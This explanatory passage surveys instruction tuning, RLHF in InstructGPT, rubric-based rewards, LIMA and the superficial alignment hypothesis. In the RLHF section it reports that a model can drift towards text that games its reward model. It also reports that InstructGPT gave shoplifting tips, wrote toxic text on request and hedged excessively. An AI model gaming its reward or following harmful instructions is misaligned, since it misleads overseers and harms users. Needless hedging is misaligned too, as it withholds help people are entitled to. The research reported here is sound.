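Some of the reported progress also came from learning what an answer should look like. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) tuned a T5 model with 770 million parameters on Super-NaturalInstructions. Before tuning, the model gave one of the permitted labels in 27% of classification cases. After training on one example per task, it did so in 97%, and its accuracy rose from 13% to 43%, about the same as the 42.6% scored by picking a permitted label at random. With 200 examples per task, accuracy reached 52%, so the model eventually learned more than the format.

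The same effect distorts comparisons between models. T0 scored only 34% on these classification tasks, worse than random guessing, because over a third of its answers weren't permitted labels. When Kung and Peng forced it to choose a permitted one, it scored 51%, ahead of a model tuned on Super-NaturalInstructions that had seemed much better.

### Whether the models read the instruction

Sanh and colleagues took no position on why prompts help. Albert Webson, one of T0's creators, studied the question with Ellie Pavlick. They wrote more than 30 templates for inference, some deliberately useless. A useless template might insert "is this a sports news?", a question about grammar, or a remark about overcooked bonito flakes between the premise about weapons and its hypothesis. A person who took the sports question literally would answer no for every pair about Iraq.

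T0++, the most thoroughly trained version of T0, scored 78% on RTE both when the prompt asked whether the hypothesis was justified and when it asked "Is that grammatically correct?" The sentences in RTE are all grammatical, so a model that answered the grammar question would have said yes every time and scored 52.7%. T0++ scored 72% when the question was replaced with a complaint about the inflections of Middle English.

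Webson and Pavlick also trained models on 4 to 256 examples with each template. The models learned just as fast from irrelevant templates as from proper instructions. GPT-3 showed the same pattern with 16 examples in its prompt. The answer words made a much larger difference. In one model trained on 32 examples, swapping the meanings of "yes" and "no" lowered median accuracy by 22 points. Models also learned faster from a misleading question with "yes" and "no" as answers than from a correct one with "cat" and "dog".

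The natural explanation is that the models recognised the task from its outline. Two related sentences followed by a choice between yes and no look like inference, and the words in between hardly matter. Those words still had some effect, since most models did much worse without them. When given no further examples, T0++ also did significantly better on average with proper instructions than with any of the useless kinds, although some individual templates did surprisingly well.

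The argument also assumes that useless instructions would confuse people. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* They collected 597 responses online and discarded those of 93 participants who had answered too fast. Each person saw one test item before anything else, so that earlier items couldn't reveal the task. For misleading prompts, the researchers chose sentences where the literal question and the inference question had opposite answers. One passage explains that a male rabbit is called a buck and a female a doe, and the sentence below it calls the female a buck. A reader should say yes when asked whether the two share many words, but no when asked whether the second follows from the first.

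People ignored irrelevant remarks and judged the inference anyway. With the complaint about Middle English they scored 79%, against 83% for T0++ and for Flan-T5, and 75% for GPT-4. This part of the original criticism therefore fails, because people also guess the likely task from the outline. However, people answered misleading questions as written, while T0++ and Flan-T5 mostly went on judging inference. GPT-4 was closer to people, though its results varied a lot between prompts. Webson and colleagues thought its scale, better data and training on human preferences might explain this, but OpenAI had published too little for them to tell.

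People can also abandon an instruction when the evidence contradicts it. In a small pilot, students answered 32 items and learned after each one whether they were right. The feedback always treated the task as inference, even when the instructions described a different task. One student told to judge paraphrases soon switched to judging inference. Another, who had been asked about grammar, eventually said the question should be changed.

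All these experiments changed the prompt at or shortly before testing. Kung and Peng instead changed the instructions during instruction tuning. They cut each definition down to the list of permitted labels, or deleted it if the task had no fixed labels. The resulting models did almost as well as models trained on full definitions. However, every prompt still contained two worked examples, which could have shown the model what to do.

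Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Did You Read the Instructions?*, looked more closely at which parts of a definition matter. They sorted the text of every English definition in Super-NaturalInstructions by what it described, removed one kind of content at a time, and retrained two sizes of T5. Their prompts also had two examples. The scores below are for new classification tasks and measure overlap with the correct answer on a scale of 0 to 100:

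| Definition in the prompt | 770 million weights | 3 billion weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 60.2 | 70.8 |
| Without explanations of the labels | 57.4 | 61.3 |
| Without any information about the labels | 55.1 | 55.3 |
| Complete, but with the words shuffled | 57.2 | 64.1 |
| None | 53.5 | 55.6 |
| Only keywords for the kind of task, plus the labels | 59.3 | 73.4 |

The larger model lost almost ten points without the explanations of the labels, while the smaller one lost fewer than three. This fits Kung and Peng's result, since their T5 was the smaller size, and suggests that larger models use more of what an instruction contains. But even the larger model did slightly better with a line of keywords than with full sentences, and Yin and colleagues could delete about 60% of the words from definitions without lowering its scores. The model needed enough information to identify the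 task and the answers, but much of the wording written for annotators was unnecessary.

### Instructions that contradict a habit

On a familiar task, a model gives the same answer whether it reads the instruction or only recognises the task. Newer tests therefore use instructions that require responses training has made unlikely.

*Inverse IFEval* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and several Chinese universities, reverses the conventions that annotators follow when they write example answers for fine-tuning, producing eight types of unusual instruction. A model may have to give advice without lists or paragraph breaks, write code without comments, or answer a question wrongly on purpose. The test has 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese. Language models graded the answers and agreed with human experts 98% of the time.

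The table shows some of the English scores. The models date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

| Model | All eight types | Deliberately wrong answers | Code without comments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3, high reasoning effort | 75.7 | 78.9 | 82.9 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 73.7 | 75.3 | 83.7 |
| Claude 4 Opus, with reasoning | 67.2 | 90.3 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3 235B, with reasoning | 54.2 | 58.4 | 79.7 |
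| GPT-4.1 | 50.3 | 30.8 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3 235B, without reasoning | 40.3 | 21.9 | 85.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34.4 | 0.0 | 72.0 |

Models that reasoned before answering generally did better, as in Camassa and Shiller's tests, but not on every type of request. With reasoning, Qwen3 scored 36 points higher when asked for wrong answers but slightly lower on code. Low scores for wrong answers are hard to interpret because developers train models to be accurate, so a model may understand the request and still give the true answer. The researchers compare such requests to the puzzles in an IQ test, which people don't encounter in daily life, and don't claim that the requests are useful in practice.

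Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, checked first that a model could do the ordinary task. In July 2026 they tested five sizes of Qwen3.5, an instruction-tuned model. Each model answered the same items under a normal instruction and under an altered one: choose a wrong option, give the opposite sentiment, or return twice the result of a calculation. Their failure rate counts only items that the model got right under the normal instruction. It is the share of these for which the model gave the normal answer again when told not to. The table has one dataset for each task, averaged over three wordings of the instruction:

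| Weights | Wrong option (school reading tests) | Opposite sentiment (film reviews) | Twice the result (arithmetic) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 billion | 95.7% | 93.6% | 60.7% |
| 2 billion | 98.0% | 84.1% | 21.5% |
| 4 billion | 80.7% | 36.8% | 19.9% |
| 9 billion | 25.1% | 49.9% | 5.2% |
| 27 billion | 4.2% | 8.6% | 17.7% |

Random answers would produce a failure rate of 25% in the first column and 50% in the second. The smallest models failed far more often, so they were doing the usual task and not just answering badly. They resemble T0++ with its misleading prompts, though they are five years newer. The largest model nearly always complied on the reading tests and the reviews. Arithmetic was an exception, which Farajidizaji and Raina couldn't explain. The arithmetic figures for the two smallest models mean little, because these models solved fewer than 10% of the 180 problems in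 the first place.

Farajidizaji and Raina switched off reasoning, and for the reading tests and reviews they took the first word of the answer. A model told to find the true sentiment and then reverse it therefore had to do both steps before writing anything. Some failures may come from this restriction rather than from disregarding the instruction.

The results for mid-sized models depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. On a set of financial news sentences, the model with 9 billion weights had an average failure rate of 57%, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points across three ways of asking for the opposite sentiment. Testing only one of those prompts could have given a very misleading impression of how well the model follows instructions.

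## InstructGPT and training on human preferences

FLAN and T0 learned from datasets that pair every input with a correct output. OpenAI's customers mostly asked GPT-3 for things that have no single correct output, such as a short story, an advertisement or ideas for regaining interest in a career. Two good stories may not have a sentence in common, so comparing a model's story with a reference story reveals little about its quality. But people can usually tell which of two stories they prefer, and Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used such judgements to train GPT-3 further, calling the result InstructGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). OpenAI made it the default for its customers in January 2022, though according to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the versions it sold were trained with a slightly different method using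 the same human feedback.

### What customers asked for

Most of the prompts came from the Playground, a web page where customers could try OpenAI's models by hand. The researchers removed personal details, took at most about 200 prompts from any one customer, and kept the customers in the test set out of the training set. Contractors sorted the prompts by purpose. The examples below paraphrase ones that the researchers wrote to resemble real requests:

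| Purpose | Share | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing new text | 45.6% | A story about a bear who befriends a seal |
| Open questions | 12.4% | Who built the Statue of Liberty? |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | Ten science fiction books to read next |
| Chat | 8.4% | A conversation with a sarcastic chatbot |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | Making a formal text more light-hearted |
| Summarising | 4.2% | A summary for a seven-year-old |
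| Classification | 3.5% | Rating a text's sarcasm from 1 to 10 |
| Questions about a given text | 2.6% | The moral of a short story |
| Extraction | 1.9% | All the place names in an article |
| Other | 3.5% | An unfinished sentence |

Sorting messages, as in the online shop's refund task, is classification. Classification and question answering together made up about 18% of the requests, but they are much more prominent in academic collections such as FLAN's because a program can score the answers.

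At first OpenAI had few instructions to train on. Customers seldom gave GPT-3 any, presumably because it followed them poorly. They were more likely to type the start of a list, such as one of boys' names, and let the model continue it. So the contractors, whom the paper calls labellers, wrote the first instructions. In early 2021 OpenAI released a model trained on their answers, and the people who tried it supplied most of the later prompts.

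### Demonstrations, rankings and rewards

In the first stage, labellers wrote a good answer to each prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations. The training set had 12,725 prompts, of which labellers wrote 11,295. The researchers made several prompts out of one instruction by attaching different worked examples to it, so the set had fewer distinct instructions than prompts.

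The researchers trained the model on the demonstrations 16 times over. After the first pass, it got worse at predicting demonstrations it hadn't seen, which would normally be a reason to stop, but people still preferred the answers of models trained for longer. This is probably because each demonstration is only one of many good answers, so a model's answers can improve without getting closer to the demonstration's exact wording.

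The second stage used 33,207 prompts. For each one a labeller ranked between four and nine answers from the models, with ties allowed. Ranking four answers gives six pairs, and ranking nine gives 36. On these pairs the researchers trained a reward model, a network with 6 billion weights that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the reward r. The difference between two rewards determines how likely a labeller is to prefer one answer to the other:

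p(labeller prefers answer 1) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

The function σ is the one that turned the refund classifier's score into a probability. If the labeller preferred answer 1, the loss for the pair is −log σ(r₁ − r₂), which is small when the reward model scored answer 1 well above answer 2.

Suppose the shop asks for a reply to a customer whose refund is late, and a labeller ranks four drafts in the order A, B, C, D. The reward model currently gives them 2.0, 1.0, 1.5 and −1.0 (made-up numbers), so it has B and C the wrong way round:

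| Pair, preferred draft first | Difference in reward | Predicted probability of this preference | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| A and C | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| A and D | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| B and C | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| B and D | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| C and D | 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The average loss is 0.34, and almost half of it comes from B and C. The next weight update will raise B's reward and lower C's.

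Labellers agreed on only about 73% of comparisons. The formula can represent this disagreement as a small difference in reward. If 73% of people prefer one answer and 27% the other, the loss is lowest when the rewards differ by log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. But the next stage of training favours whichever answer has the higher reward, so the minority's preference has little influence on what the model writes.

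In the third stage, the model from the first stage answered customers' prompts (31,144 different ones), the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. This is reinforcement learning, and because the rewards derive from people's judgements, the whole method is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Nobody had to read the answers at this stage. The training maximised:

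average of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ] + γ × average of log π(z)

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, and z is a piece of GPT-3's pre-training text. π is the probability the model now assigns to a text, and π₀ is the probability it assigned before reinforcement learning began.

The first term is the reward, and the second is a penalty for drifting away from the earlier model. If an answer has become 1,000 times as probable as it was, the logarithm is 6.9, and with the researchers' β of 0.02 the penalty subtracts 0.14 from the reward. The reward model only approximates what labellers like, so without a penalty a model can drift towards unusual text that scores highly but that people would dislike. Labellers gave poor ratings to models trained with β at 0 or at 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. The last term, with γ set to 27.8, is ordinary next-token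 training to preserve what the model learned in pre-training.

### Results on customers' prompts and on benchmarks

Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The largest InstructGPT also beat every other model of its own size:

| Opponent with 175 billion weights | Comparisons won by InstructGPT |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 85% |
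| GPT-3 with a carefully chosen few-shot prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0's data | 79% |
| GPT-3 tuned on FLAN's data | 78% |
| GPT-3 tuned on the demonstrations only | 73% |

The last row shows how much the second and third stages added. The second row shows how much of GPT-3's weakness a better prompt could fix. Two of the researchers competed to find that prompt, each spending an hour looking for the text that would raise GPT-3's reward the most. OpenAI described the training as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had, since the training used less than 2% of the computing and data that pre-training did.

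These comparisons favoured InstructGPT, because the test prompts came from people using its earlier versions and the judges were the labellers whose preferences it had learned. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with GPT-3 using prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and again using new labellers who had contributed no training data. The results hardly changed. The comparison with FLAN and T0 mainly shows that academic datasets were a poor match for what customers wanted. The researchers thought the most broadly capable model would be trained on both kinds of data.

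InstructGPT also made up facts less often. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from a given text, such as summaries, it added information that wasn't in the text 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

On several standard tests, however, the training made the model worse. The table gives scores without examples in the prompt, all for models with 175 billion weights. SQuAD and DROP consist of questions about a passage, and DROP's often require some counting or arithmetic:

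| Test | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | Reinforcement learning without pre-training text | InstructGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD (version 2) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English, BLEU | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| Choosing an ending (HellaSwag), % | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

The researchers called such losses an "alignment tax" and worried that they would tempt developers to use less aligned models. Mixing in pre-training text recovered most of the loss on SQuAD and translation, but hardly any on DROP, where training on demonstrations alone had caused most of the loss. With a few examples in the prompt, InstructGPT came within two points of GPT-3 on DROP, which suggests that part of the problem was the form of its answers. In tests on the smallest model, strengthening the penalty for drift instead didn't restore the scores,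 even with a β 100 times higher.

Ouyang and colleagues also listed mistakes they had noticed in use. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories about the benefits. It replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome when asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin. It also did worse when a prompt contained several conditions, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France, or when it had to write a summary with a fixed number of sentences.

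### The guidelines and the people who applied them

The customer's prompt specified the task but rarely what would make an answer good. OpenAI defined that in written guidelines for the labellers. As with older labelled datasets, the model was trained only on the labellers' decisions, not on the guidelines themselves.

In its guidelines for the final evaluation, OpenAI asked labellers to look for helpful, truthful and harmless answers, and explained each word. A helpful answer, for example, addresses the question the user meant to ask, doesn't assume that "football" means the American game, and asks for clarification if the instruction is too confusing. Truthfulness and harmlessness usually took priority over helpfulness, but a labeller could prefer a much more helpful answer that was only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medicine or law. In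 borderline cases, labellers were to consider which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

OpenAI evaluated the model by different priorities from those it used in training, when it told labellers to put helpfulness to the user first. As a result, InstructGPT gave practical tips when a user asked how to steal from a grocery store. When told to be as biased and offensive as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 because it followed instructions better. The researchers thought that following harmful instructions was perhaps their models' greatest limitation.

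They traced the excessive hedging to the guidelines as well. They had asked labellers to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and suspected that the reward model had learned to favour hedging in general. A person who read that request would probably see that it doesn't apply to the question about pumpkins, but the reward model had only the rankings to learn from. They attributed the answer about socks to the training prompts, which contained few questions with false premises.

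The guidelines left many cases open, and in those cases the outcome depended on who the labellers were. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, selecting them partly for how often they agreed with the researchers on which texts were sensitive and how to rank answers. Of the 19 who answered an anonymous survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35. At least 96% of the training data was in English. The researchers revised the guidelines during the project and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, so the guidelines never contained all the instructions labellers received.

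Most comparisons were judged by only one person because of cost. The new labellers who also preferred InstructGPT came from the same two companies, so their agreement is weak evidence about what anyone else would prefer. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model to a particular group's preferences, including their own, and that the average preference may be the wrong target when a text mainly affects a minority.

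### From rankings to written criteria

Later models such as OLMo keep the same order of stages, as *Olmo 3* (2025) documents. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reuses the first two OLMo stages and gives their sizes as 2.1 million example answers and 150,000 pairs of better and worse answers. InstructGPT had far fewer example answers but more pairs, since its rankings yielded roughly ten pairs for each of 33,207 prompts. OLMo's second stage uses direct preference optimisation, which trains the model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

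The source of the judgements has changed more. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer. For open-ended requests, developers increasingly use rubrics, or lists of written criteria. An LLM judge, a language model that grades answers, checks each criterion, and a formula combines the results into one reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has a language model write a rubric for each question, with criteria marked as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. For the reply about a late refund, an essential criterion might be that it gives a date for the payment, an important one that it explains the delay, and an optional one that it is short. With made-up weights of 5, 3 and 1, a short reply that gives the date without an explanation would score 6 out of 9. A rubric shows the reasons for a reward, which a ranking doesn't, but as *A Cheap Verifier is Good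 Enough* (2026) points out, training then depends heavily on the quality of the judge.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, went a long way in this direction with its V4 models, released in April 2026. According to the technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company stopped using reward models like InstructGPT's, which require extensive human annotation. For tasks that are hard to check, it used data with rubrics and a generative reward model, a language model that reasons in text about an answer before scoring it. The same model writes and scores the answers, and reinforcement learning trains it in both roles together. DeepSeek reports that this needed only a small, varied set of human annotations and made the scoring very robust. One worry is that a model that grades its own work may overlook the mistakes it tends to make.

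Other developers still collect many human judgements to train the judge. In NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a reward model trained partly on human preferences assesses the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, scores each for helpfulness and then ranks them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which reward models of this kind handled unfamiliar answers better than those that output only a number, which makes it harder for a bad answer to earn a high reward. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) combines the two approaches. The reward is an average of scores on separate criteria, but the training data include newly collected preferences.

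Human preferences can also determine what goes into a rubric. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) uses people's choices between research reports to train a model that writes a rubric for each request. On held-out choices, request-specific rubrics predicted which report people preferred better than general criteria written by humans did. It is less clear whether rubrics or preferences are the better training signal in specialist fields. Few studies compare the two directly, which *JudgmentBench* (2026) attributes to a lack of data in which the same experts provide both for the same tasks.

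## LIMA and how little training instruction following needs

OpenAI trained InstructGPT on answers that people had written or ranked for tens of thousands of prompts. A year later, *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned a base model on only 1,000 examples, without rankings or reinforcement learning. People often liked the model's answers as much as those of commercial chatbots. The result started a long argument about what a model learns from fine-tuning and what it has already learned before then.

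### A thousand chosen examples

The base model was Meta's LLaMA, with 65 billion weights. Of the 1,000 examples, 400 were questions and answers from Stack Exchange, and 200 were wikiHow articles with the title as the prompt. Another 150 were stories from a Reddit writing forum, and 50 came from Super-NaturalInstructions. The researchers wrote the remaining 200.

LIMA aimed for varied prompts but answers in a single style, that of a helpful assistant. It therefore used top-rated Stack Exchange answers and excluded any that were short, written in the first person or dependent on other answers. Answers written specifically for the dataset usually acknowledged the question before answering it.

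Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other models. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good in 65% of cases against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Claude and 43% against GPT-4. These figures include ties, so people preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time. Most of the test prompts came from colleagues of the people who wrote the training prompts, and the two groups had talked, which may have helped LIMA a little.

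Smaller experiments with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA suggested why so few examples were enough. ChatGPT graded the model's responses on a six-point scale, and filtering the Stack Exchange training answers for quality and style raised the average grade by half a point. Using up to 16 times as many filtered examples didn't raise it. Variety seemed to matter more than the number of examples, as it had for FLAN.

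At first, LIMA was trained only on examples with one prompt and one answer, and it failed in 15 of 42 replies in longer conversations. After the researchers added 30 example conversations and trained it again, it failed in 1 of 46. Thirty conversations seem too few to teach a model to converse, so Zhou and colleagues concluded that it had learned how in pre-training.

### A hypothesis that could fail

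LIMA generalised this into the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and that later training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. On this view, the base model can already write good answers as well as many other kinds of text, and tuning makes it produce the good answers.

The hypothesis is hard to refute when worded like this, because if a tuned model solves a problem that its base model couldn't, a supporter can reply that the ability was already there and tuning exposed it. But researchers can test two of its consequences. On a task with right and wrong answers, accuracy should rise over the first few examples and then level off once the model has learned the format. If accuracy keeps rising long after that, the hypothesis is wrong for that task. Showing the base model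 the right format in a prompt should also produce nearly the same results as tuning it.

### A styled prompt in place of training

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tested the second consequence. They had the chat version of Llama 2 answer 1,000 prompts, then gave the base model the text preceding each token of the answers and checked how it ranked the token the chat version had chosen. The base model ranked that token first in 77.7% of cases and among its top three in 92.2%. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly stylistic words, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or the beginnings of refusals. The two versions also differed less as an answer went on.

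These percentages are less conclusive than they look, because the base model was continuing an answer that the chat version had already begun. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, add that a weak chess program may agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but working out which moves to change, and how, could still be very complicated.

Lin and colleagues then wrote a prompt for base models called URIAL. It has a system prompt describing a helpful, honest assistant and three questions with model answers, 1,011 tokens in all. The answers restate the question in a friendly way, give a numbered list where it suits and end with a summary. One question asks how to torture a friend who stole money, and the answer offers sympathy and better ideas. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the results from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factuality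 and safety:

| Base model | Question in a simple template | URIAL | Tuned version from the developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With examples in a plain style and no system prompt, Llama 2 7B scored 3.18, so most of URIAL's gain came from its style and system prompt. About a third of the difference between 3.18 and 4.33 came from safety scores.

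URIAL did less well in a wider test. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tried it with more base models on MT-Bench, a benchmark in which each question has a follow-up. On the first questions, it matched the developers' tuned versions only for Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. It did much worse on the follow-ups, possibly because its prompt contains no conversations with follow-ups. Lin and colleagues also found URIAL weak at mathematics and coding, and thought those tasks might still need tuning.

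### Answers without instructions, one narrow task, and three rules

Hewitt and colleagues looked for the least that would make a base model follow instructions. They used Llama 2 7B and an early OLMo model of the same size. For each, they also fine-tuned a version on LIMA's examples in the ordinary way, as the standard of comparison. An LLM judge chose between the two versions' answers, so 50% in the table would mean equal quality:

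| Change to the base model | Llama 2 7B wins | OLMo 7B wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Training on LIMA's answers without the instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Training on 1,000 maths word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Training on 571 poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Training on 374 short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Training on 1,000 recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Training on 1,000 chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |
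| Three hand-written rules, no training | 24.4% | not reported |

**Answers without instructions.** Ordinary instruction tuning minimises the average of −log p(answer | instruction). Here the researchers replaced every instruction with an empty string, so the training data didn't show which answer belongs to which instruction. The model still won 43% of the time, which suggests that it had learned the connection between instructions and answers in pre-training.

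To check, they took random pairs of instructions and compared the probability of an instruction's own answer with that of the other instruction's answer. The untuned Llama 2 gave the instruction's own answer the higher probability in 80.4% of cases, and the instruction-tuned version did so in 77.4%. A base model therefore usually gives a fitting answer more probability than an unrelated one, but it gives still more to text that isn't an answer. Suppose the online shop asks for a reply to a customer whose refund is late, and the base model assigns probabilities in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1 (made-up numbers) to another exercise, a suitable reply and a cake recipe. If training makes everything that looks like an answer ten times as probable, the ratio becomes 6 to 30 to 10, and the suitable reply is now the most probable.

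Models trained on a single narrow task mostly gave ordinary answers to ordinary questions. This suggests that tuning does more than teach what good answers look like, since otherwise a model trained on poems should write poems whatever the request. The model trained on maths problems still ended its answers with four hash signs and a whole number, as its training data did. The exception was the model trained on chess games, which wrote chess games in reply to almost everything. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is because nearly all chess games begin with one of a few moves.

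**Three rules.** The last experiment left the model's weights alone and adjusted its probabilities at each step:

p(next token) = p_base(next token) × p_rules(next token) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The first rule makes the end of the answer steadily more likely as the answer gets longer. The second raises or lowers the scores of 15 fixed tokens. For instance, it lowers the scores of "I" and "We", which base models often used to begin mistaken refusals. The third penalises any token that has already appeared. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that the base model gives "I" a probability of 0.60, "The" 0.30 and "Sure" 0.10. If a rule lowers the score of "I" by 2, the probability of "I" is multiplied by e^−2, or 0.135. After rescaling, "I" has 0.17, "The" 0.62 and "Sure" 0.21. Removing any one of the three rules cut the win rate to between 10% and 16%.

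A score of 24% is still poor, especially against another small model tuned on 1,000 examples. Hewitt and colleagues print three sample answers from the rule-based model and call only one really good. Their experiments are better evidence that a base model easily switches from continuing a text to answering it than that it answers well. Llama 2's developers may have included instructions in its pre-training data, but OLMo's developers didn't include any on purpose, and its results were similar.

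### Training data written by a model

If tuning adds little knowledge, the examples needn't come from people. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) had GPT-3 write its own, starting from 175 tasks the researchers had written. At each step, GPT-3 received a prompt with eight instructions, six written by people and two by GPT-3, and wrote new ones, then inputs and answers for them. For classification tasks, it wrote the label first and then a matching input, because otherwise most of the inputs had the same label. A filter discarded any instruction too similar to an existing one.

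This produced 52,445 instructions. One of the researchers checked 200 of them, each with one example, and found only 54% free of errors. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on the full set still raised its score on the test tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of an early InstructGPT trained on human demonstrations. The scores measure overlap with reference answers. GPT-3 wrote the examples itself, so they can hardly have taught it new facts. Part of the gain probably came from learning to end its answers, because the original GPT-3 usually wrote irrelevant, repetitive text without stopping.

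Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, used the same idea with a stronger model as the teacher. DaVinci003 generated 52,000 instructions and answers for less than $500, and fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA model (7 billion weights) on them cost less than $100. In a blind comparison by five of the researchers, Alpaca won 90 times and DaVinci003 89 times. Taori and colleagues noted that Alpaca made things up more often than its teacher. For example, it gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, which stopped being the capital in 1974.

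In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) examined such copies more thoroughly. They fine-tuned models on up to 150 million tokens, mostly ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, the copies did no better than their base models and sometimes did worse. On factual questions, the 13-billion-weight LLaMA's score fell from 20% to 15% after fine-tuning, while ChatGPT scored 31%.

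The copies had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA did too 13% of the time before training and 81% after, close to the 83% for ChatGPT's own second attempt. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When asked to compare two machine-learning algorithms, one copy gave an overview, a neat list of differences and a summary, but it was wrong throughout. Crowd workers without expert knowledge could easily miss such errors.

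The same LLaMA did better, scoring 27%, after training on 6,000 short factual questions with answers by ChatGPT. It may have learned some facts from them, or only how to give the short answers that the test required.

### Tasks where more data keeps helping

Gudibande and colleagues took their results as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, since tuning had changed the models' style but not their knowledge. But the results also weaken the evidence from LIMA, URIAL and Alpaca, because that evidence comes from people or language models judging answers as a whole, and such judges can mistake good style for ability.

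In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school maths problems. The first copy answered 14.7% of new maths problems correctly and the second 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to those problems using LIMA's own instructions for judges, it preferred the first copy's answer in 84.4% of cases and the second's in 0.24%.

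They also tested whether accuracy levels off as training examples are added. Across several models and tasks, accuracy followed a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), where P is accuracy and D is the number of examples. If b were 5, for instance, each doubling of the data would multiply accuracy by 2^(1/5), or about 1.15. They also had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by cause. Training on 100 examples removed most formatting errors, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training set of 7,500 maths problems. They called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

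Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, defend a more precise version, which doesn't require accuracy to reach its maximum quickly. They measure how much information a model needs for a given level of performance δ:

C(task at level δ | model) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ using the model

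The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights, all compressed. The hypothesis is that for many hard tasks a short program is enough once it has access to a pre-trained model. No one can compute the length of the shortest program, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit on it. For OLMo 3 32B, a program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised accuracy on school maths to 72.2%, whereas none of the three base models tested got above 29.6% without help. Much larger programs added only a few points.

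The same paper contains evidence that post-training adds more than form. The researchers' best maths score with SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, rose from 58.4% after pre-training to 82.8% after post-training. Their best score on a test of following instructions rose from 49.6% to 70.5%. SmolLM3's developers had included the training sets for both tests in the post-training data, which could explain part of the gain.

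Developers still use more than 1,000 examples. OLMo's developers used over two million, and later also rewarded the model for correct answers. The amount of data alone doesn't refute the hypothesis, since developers may need it for reliability or to cover many separate skills. But rewarding correct answers is meant to improve the model's ability, which LIMA's training was not. Pre-training and instruction training are also less distinct now, because developers often put instructions into the pre-training data. This makes it harder to tell what a base model learned from ordinary text.

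### What tuning changes inside the network

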